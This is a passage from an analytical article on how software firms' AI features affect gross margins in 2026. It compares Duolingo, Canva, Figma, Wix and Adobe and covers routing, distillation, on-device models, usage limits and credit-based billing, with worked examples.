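Investment firms' surveys of AI margins give lower figures than most company accounts. The ICONIQ survey that Nicolo cites is typical, with a projected average of 52% for 2026. All the respondents worked at software companies that build AI products, so the survey leaves out firms that tried and gave up, and firms that use AI only as a small free extra. The executives reported their own figures, and the 52% was a forecast. ICONIQ invests in software companies, so it has an interest in showing that margins start low and improve, though it would also lose money if it relied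 on wrong figures. The 52% also covers only AI products. If Figma's older products still earned 91% and its AI products earned 52%, AI would have to bring in only about 15% of revenue to lower its overall margin to 85%.

### Why the results differ

The firms differ in who gets the expensive features, how much computing each use takes, and whose models they run:

| Firm | Who gets the costly AI features | Change in cost of use | Effect on the accounts |
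|---|---|---|---|
| Duolingo | Subscribers | Video Call from 30 cents to under one cent | Gross margin 72.6% in Q2 2026, forecast to fall to about 70% |
| Canva | A limited release | Down nearly 90% per task since April 2026 | Growth forecast cut from 30% to 20% |
| Figma | Customers with AI credits, and for a time unpaid testers | Not published | Gross margin from above 90% to the mid-80s |
| Wix (Base44 only) | The app builder's customers | Not published | Product margin reportedly from about zero to about 60% |
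| Adobe | Mostly subscribers | Not published | Gross margin unchanged at 89% |

Free users are expensive only if they can use an expensive feature. About 91% of Duolingo's monthly users do not pay for a subscription, yet its margin rose slightly over the year to June 2026. Duolingo gave free users short exercises and lessons that it had made in advance, and kept open-ended conversations for subscribers. Figma's margin fell by about six points over the same year, although Figma, like Adobe, depends much more on paying customers.

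Canva came closest to offering costly agents to a mostly free audience, and it could not afford to continue at the planned speed. This fits the example firm, where users who paid nothing accounted for two thirds of the AI bill. But Canva is only one case, and outsiders cannot check its figures.

The amount of computing per use seems to matter more than the number of users. Video Call originally cost 60 times as much to run as the half-cent task in the example firm. Features that write whole applications, such as Figma's and Wix's, also use many tokens. Figma's gross margin fell much further than Duolingo's or Adobe's, and Base44 reportedly had almost no gross margin at first. A feature that summarises or corrects a few lines would have to be extraordinarily popular to reduce margins as much.

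A rise in AI costs is easier to see at a company with a high starting margin. Figma's cost of revenue was only about nine cents per dollar of revenue, so six more cents raised that share by two thirds. Duolingo already paid app stores and other suppliers about 27 cents of each dollar, and it can offset part of a rise in AI costs by saving on some of those payments or selling more advertisements. A steady margin at Duolingo is therefore weaker evidence that AI is cheap than a steady margin would be at Figma.

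All the firms that cut their costs sharply did so after changing their models or the software around them, and none had to own a data centre. Duolingo moved to open models, and in August its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said he would move everything to them if he could. Wix built its own models, and Canva rebuilt its product. Figma is shifting more of its work to its own model, though its margin had not returned to its old level by the autumn. A small app can rent a chip and run a free model on it if it has enough users to keep the chip busy.

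When a feature becomes cheaper to run, these firms tend to offer more of it rather than keep all the savings as profit. Duolingo used its cheaper calls to reach ten times as many people, and forecast a lower margin as a result. Figma gave its customers more credits. The firms' gross margins therefore depend on how much they choose to offer as well as on the price of a token.

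## How do firms cut the cost or pass it on?

Duolingo, Canva and Wix made their AI features cheaper to run, and Figma began charging for its AI features based on usage. Larger companies did both in 2026, and some also reduced what free users get.

### Sending easy requests to small models

A small model can handle many requests, such as shortening an email or fixing its grammar, about as well as a firm's best model. A router is a program, often a small AI model itself, that estimates how hard each request is and chooses a model to answer it.

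Routing can save a lot because model prices differ so much. The short request priced earlier costs 0.045 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.8 cents on Gemini 4 Argon, 40 times as much. If a router sends 90% of such requests to Haiku and 10% to Argon, the average cost is 0.22 cents, 88% less than using Argon alone. Argon then accounts for about four fifths of the bill. Sending Argon 5% of requests instead of 10% would cut the bill by another 40%, while halving the price of Haiku would cut it by 9%.

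In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that 90% of Copilot queries used "auto mode", a router that picks a model for each task by quality, speed and cost (Millward, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, 2026). Microsoft doesn't publish how many of these queries go to a small model. Paying users who reach their limit on a model they chose themselves can continue in auto mode or pay for extra use, according to Topedia Blog's *Copilot Premium users can keep using AI models after reaching their limit* (2026).

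The user's loss is harder to measure. A router will sometimes send a hard question to a weak model, and the user may never know that a better answer was available. The average difference between two good models can be modest. When Apple had people grade text answers from its standard server model and its largest one, overall satisfaction was roughly 10% higher for the largest. Apple was testing its own models. The gap is probably wider on the hardest questions, where a router's mistakes matter most.

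### Training a small model to imitate a large one

In distillation, a company runs a large model on many sample requests and trains a small model to produce similar answers. The small model has fewer parameters for the chip to read from memory, so the same chip can produce more tokens in an hour. The small model does well on requests like the samples and worse on unfamiliar ones. Apple distilled its current models from larger Gemini models, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

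*7 Ways to Handle Your AI Gross Margin Problem*, by the investor Rajaram (2026), describes how Silvia, a personal-finance company, replaced most of the leading models it had been using with a router and existing models that it fine-tuned, or trained further, on its own kind of task. Its chief executive, Anthony Pompliano, says that work that had cost about $5,000 now costs about $150, or 97% less. Silvia also runs the new models on its own hardware, so the savings don't come only from using small models, and the figure probably leaves out the engineers' pay.

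Building a small model is a fixed cost, so it suits firms with heavy use. Suppose a firm spends $1 million to cut the cost of a task from half a cent to a twentieth of a cent. The example firm, with 720 million tasks a month, would save $3.24 million a month and recover the $1 million in about nine days. A firm with a million tasks a month would save $4,500 a month and take more than 18 years to recover it.

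Sometimes a firm can use ordinary code instead of a model. Rajaram reports that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, now does this for fixed steps because it saw no reason for an agent to work out the same database query every morning.

### Moving the work to the user's device

A phone or laptop can run a small model itself, so the software company pays nothing per request. The device's buyer pays for the chip, memory and electricity. Unlike a data centre, which needs large batches, a phone can economically answer one person at a time because its owner has already paid for it and it is idle most of the day.

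Apple divides its AI work between devices and servers. Two of its five current models run on the device. The smaller, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters. The larger, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion but uses only 1 billion to 4 billion at a time. The device keeps the full model in storage and loads the parts each request needs into working memory. Apple uses this model for jobs such as dictation and reading text aloud. In Apple's own comparison, people preferred this model's dictation in 44.7% of cases and the previous system's in 17.6%.

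Device owners may have to spend a good deal to use the larger model. According to All Things How, it needs an iPhone 17 Pro or iPhone Air, an iPad with an M4 chip, or a Mac with an M3 and at least 12 gigabytes of memory. Someone with an older phone must replace it to get the features that depend on that model.

Harder requests still go to servers. Apple's standard server model and its image model run on Apple's own chips, while its largest model, for agents and complex reasoning, runs on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud. According to Apple, the features that rely on servers include the new Siri AI assistant, image generation, photo tools that extend a picture or tidy it up, and other companies' apps that call Apple's server models.

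Apple initially pays for the AI requests it handles on servers. It reportedly pays Google $1 billion a year under a cloud computing contract, according to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, though the companies have not confirmed the sum. Heavy users will soon pay part of the cost because Apple is tying daily limits on server features to its paid iCloud+ storage plans, starting with release 27.3 of its software. Plans with 200 gigabytes or more raise the limit, as Khan (2026) reports in *Apple Intelligence is no longer unlimited*, and subscribers can get up to 20 times the standard allowance, according to Chawake (2026) in *Siri AI usage limits will depend on your iCloud+ plan*. Subscribers who already needed the storage get the extra AI use at no extra charge, while anyone else has to buy storage to get it.

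Simple jobs such as setting a timer or adding a calendar event are exempt from the limits, according to Hackett (2026) in *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+*. Apple has not published how large the standard allowance is. Its terms let the limits vary with the complexity of a request and with demand on its servers, so Apple can tighten them when demand is high.

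### Limits and weaker models for free users

Google has reduced what free users of its Gemini app get. On May 17, 2026, it began measuring use by the amount of computing required, so long chats, complex prompts, videos and stronger models use up the allowance faster. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. AI Plus subscribers get twice the free allowance, AI Pro subscribers four times, and AI Ultra subscribers 20 or 80 times.

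A limit on computing controls a firm's costs better than a limit on the number of prompts. At the list prices used earlier, 20 short prompts cost about one cent on Haiku and $4.36 on Argon with long reasoning. A firm that limits computing therefore knows its largest possible bill, which it wouldn't know if it allowed 20 prompts a day instead.

Google went further on October 9, when it limited free accounts to Flash-Lite. Free users lost Flash and Pro, while AI Plus subscribers keep Flash but lose Pro, according to Google's help page *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*. AI Plus costs $4.99 a month, according to The News International's *Google Gemini access is changing* (2026), so that is now the lowest price for using Flash in the app.

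Google has not published how much the change saves. According to heise online's *Google loosens usage limits for Gemini models after user feedback*, it stopped counting Flash-Lite prompts towards users' limits in late May. This suggests that those prompts cost Google very little.

If the example firm moves its free users from the half-cent model to one that costs a twentieth of a cent per task, the monthly cost of serving them falls from $2.4 million to $240,000 and the firm's gross margin rises from 71% to about 76%. Subscribers notice no change, but free users get worse answers, and some who would have subscribed after a few good ones won't. The $2.16 million saved each month equals the gross profit from 288,000 subscribers, or 7% of the firm's total, so the firm's gross profit falls if the change reduces subscribers by more than that.

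A firm can also make free users wait until paying customers leave spare capacity. It then needs fewer machines for its busiest hour.

Free allowances also attract uses that firms never intended. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to 64 AI services, and 93% of the projects started in 2026.

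### Credits and usage-based billing

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, used to charge subscribers a flat price for a monthly allowance of "premium requests." A quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same amount. GitHub (2026) said that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of inference and could no longer sustain this pricing. In the spring it also tightened limits for individual users and paused some sales to businesses. It promised to loosen the limits once it could charge by use.

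On June 1, 2026, GitHub replaced premium requests with AI credits, which users spend at each model's published token prices. Plan prices did not change. The $10 plan includes $10 of credits a month, and the $39 plan for individuals includes $39. At the prices used earlier, $10 would buy about 22,000 short requests on Haiku or 26 runs of the 20-step agent on Argon with caching. Code completions, the short suggestions that appear as a programmer types, still use no credits. But subscribers who run out of credits can no longer continue on a cheaper model.

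If a subscriber uses all $10 of credits in a $10 plan, GitHub has sold those tokens at list price. Its gross profit then comes from paying less than list price for the computing, and from credits that other users leave unspent. GitHub now lets a business pool credits among its staff, so fewer go unused and GitHub earns less from them.

Nadella said in October that credit use by GitHub's agent features had more than doubled since the change. That growth would have added cost but little new revenue under the flat price.

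Microsoft 365 Copilot has moved only partly to metered billing. The monthly licence still covers chat, help inside Word and Excel, and ready-made research agents. Microsoft charges separately for Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out long tasks across several programs, such as comparing thousands of files. Under the terms in Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), customers since June 16 have needed a licence and have also paid for each task in Copilot Credits, at one cent per credit before any discount. The price of a task depends on the model, the information it retrieves, the tools it uses and how long it runs.

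Such bills are hard to predict. Microsoft said customers most often asked how to budget for Cowork. The company lets administrators set spending limits for a whole firm, a group or one person. It is also trying to cut the cost as well as pass it on, and has announced Cowork 1, its own fine-tuned model, to handle everyday tasks much more cheaply.

Microsoft also wants metering on by default for new buyers of Copilot Business, the $21 licence for smaller firms. Its notice to administrators set October 19 as the start date for direct purchases (DeltaPulse, *Simplifying AI access*, 2026). For sales through partners, Microsoft has postponed the change twice and now plans it for January to March 2027 (Millward, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*, 2026). Those customers will start with a limit of 4,000 credits per user a month, or $40, which they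 can set to zero. An employee who reached the limit would cost the employer $61 a month instead of $21.

The number of Copilot customers spending credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September. Microsoft did not give a starting figure. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects office customers to accept metering more slowly than programmers have.

A general price rise, like those for the office suites in 2025, is easier for customers to budget for. But everyone on the plan pays it, including people who never use the AI.

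### A $10 plan with and without a cap

A subscriber pays $10 a month and costs the firm $2 before any AI. Each AI task costs half a cent. The firm's gross profit then depends on how much she uses the feature:

| Tasks a month | AI cost | Gross profit, no cap | Gross profit, cap of 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 400 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 2,000 | $10.00 | −$2.00 | $6.00 |

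The cap guarantees that the firm earns at least $6 from every subscriber, and most subscribers never notice it. Suppose that 85 of every 100 subscribers run 100 tasks, ten run 400 and five run 2,000. The cap raises the plan's gross margin from about 69% to about 73%, and only the five heaviest users have to cut back. If one of them cancels, the firm is still $2 a month better off than when that subscriber had unlimited use.

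Stopping the service at 400 tasks is the bluntest choice. The firm could instead move her to a model that costs a twentieth of a cent, much as Copilot falls back to auto mode, or charge her one cent for each extra task. If she still runs 2,000 tasks, the results are:

| After 400 tasks | Revenue | Total cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $10.00 | $12.00 | −$2.00 | −20% |
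| The service stops | $10.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 | 60% |
| A small model takes over | $10.00 | $4.80 | $5.20 | 52% |
| Each extra task costs her one cent | $26.00 | $12.00 | $14.00 | 54% |

Charging heavy users for extra tasks earns the most money. A firm that does this can report a lower gross margin than one that cuts them off at a cap, yet make more than twice as much profit from them. The user in this example would probably drop any task worth less than a cent to her, so revenue would be lower than $26.

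Charging only for use would hurt the firm, because light users on a monthly fee pay for much more than they use. At one cent a task and no monthly fee, the subscriber with 100 tasks would pay $1 and cost the firm $2.50. Chris Miller of ATB Technologies, which sells Microsoft products, told Millward that as many as 80% of a customer's users could be wasting their licence, and that some would do better to pay by use. This helps explain why GitHub and Microsoft both kept the monthly fee and added metering.

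### Why many firms still absorb the cost

Nalpeiron's *How do B2B software companies handle the cost of AI inference?* (2026) found that 44% of firms with AI features absorb the whole cost within their existing prices. Another 42% pass on part of it through credits or token prices, and 13% pass on all of it. Nalpeiron surveyed 255 product and engineering leaders at companies that sell software to other businesses, and asked this question to the 243 whose companies have AI features.

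Nalpeiron sells tools for licensing and charging for software, so it benefits if readers conclude that they should charge. It calls the result a "monetization gap", but the wording of the answer weakens that reading. "Absorbing" the cost meant building it into existing pricing, and some firms' prices may already cover it comfortably. The survey also counts companies rather than dollars, so the 44% would include both a firm with a cheap summary button and a firm losing money on agents.

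Some firms choose to absorb the cost. Vanta, which sells security compliance software, accepts lower margins so that more customers will use its agent. Its chief executive, Christina Cacioppo, told Rajaram that customers who see a price per token compare it with what the model company charges and ask whether Vanta is worth the markup. About a quarter of Vanta's customers use the agent, and she believes that reaching three quarters would noticeably improve retention. Vanta has not published evidence that offering the feature free helps it keep customers.

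Vanta may also find it hard to start charging later, because customers will have grown used to paying nothing extra. Nadella told investors in October that Microsoft was trying to teach customers when the licence is enough and when they should pay by use.

### What is left of "free"

Better routing, smaller models and plain code reduce the computing that an answer needs, so the firm can save money without giving users less. Limits, weaker models and higher prices mostly shift the cost to users. The accounts don't show whether a firm has reduced the cost or shifted it. The example firm's margin would rise to about 76% if it served free users for a tenth of the current cost, whether it gave them the same answers or a worse model.

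A firm that recovers the cost through a limit or a price rise restores its margin by shifting the cost to users. Free Gemini users still pay nothing but get a weaker model, and iPhone owners have already paid by buying a phone that can run an AI model. On a paid plan, the subscription covers the "free" feature. If the example firm raised its price by 30 cents a month to cover subscribers' AI use, the 40% who never use the feature would pay it too.
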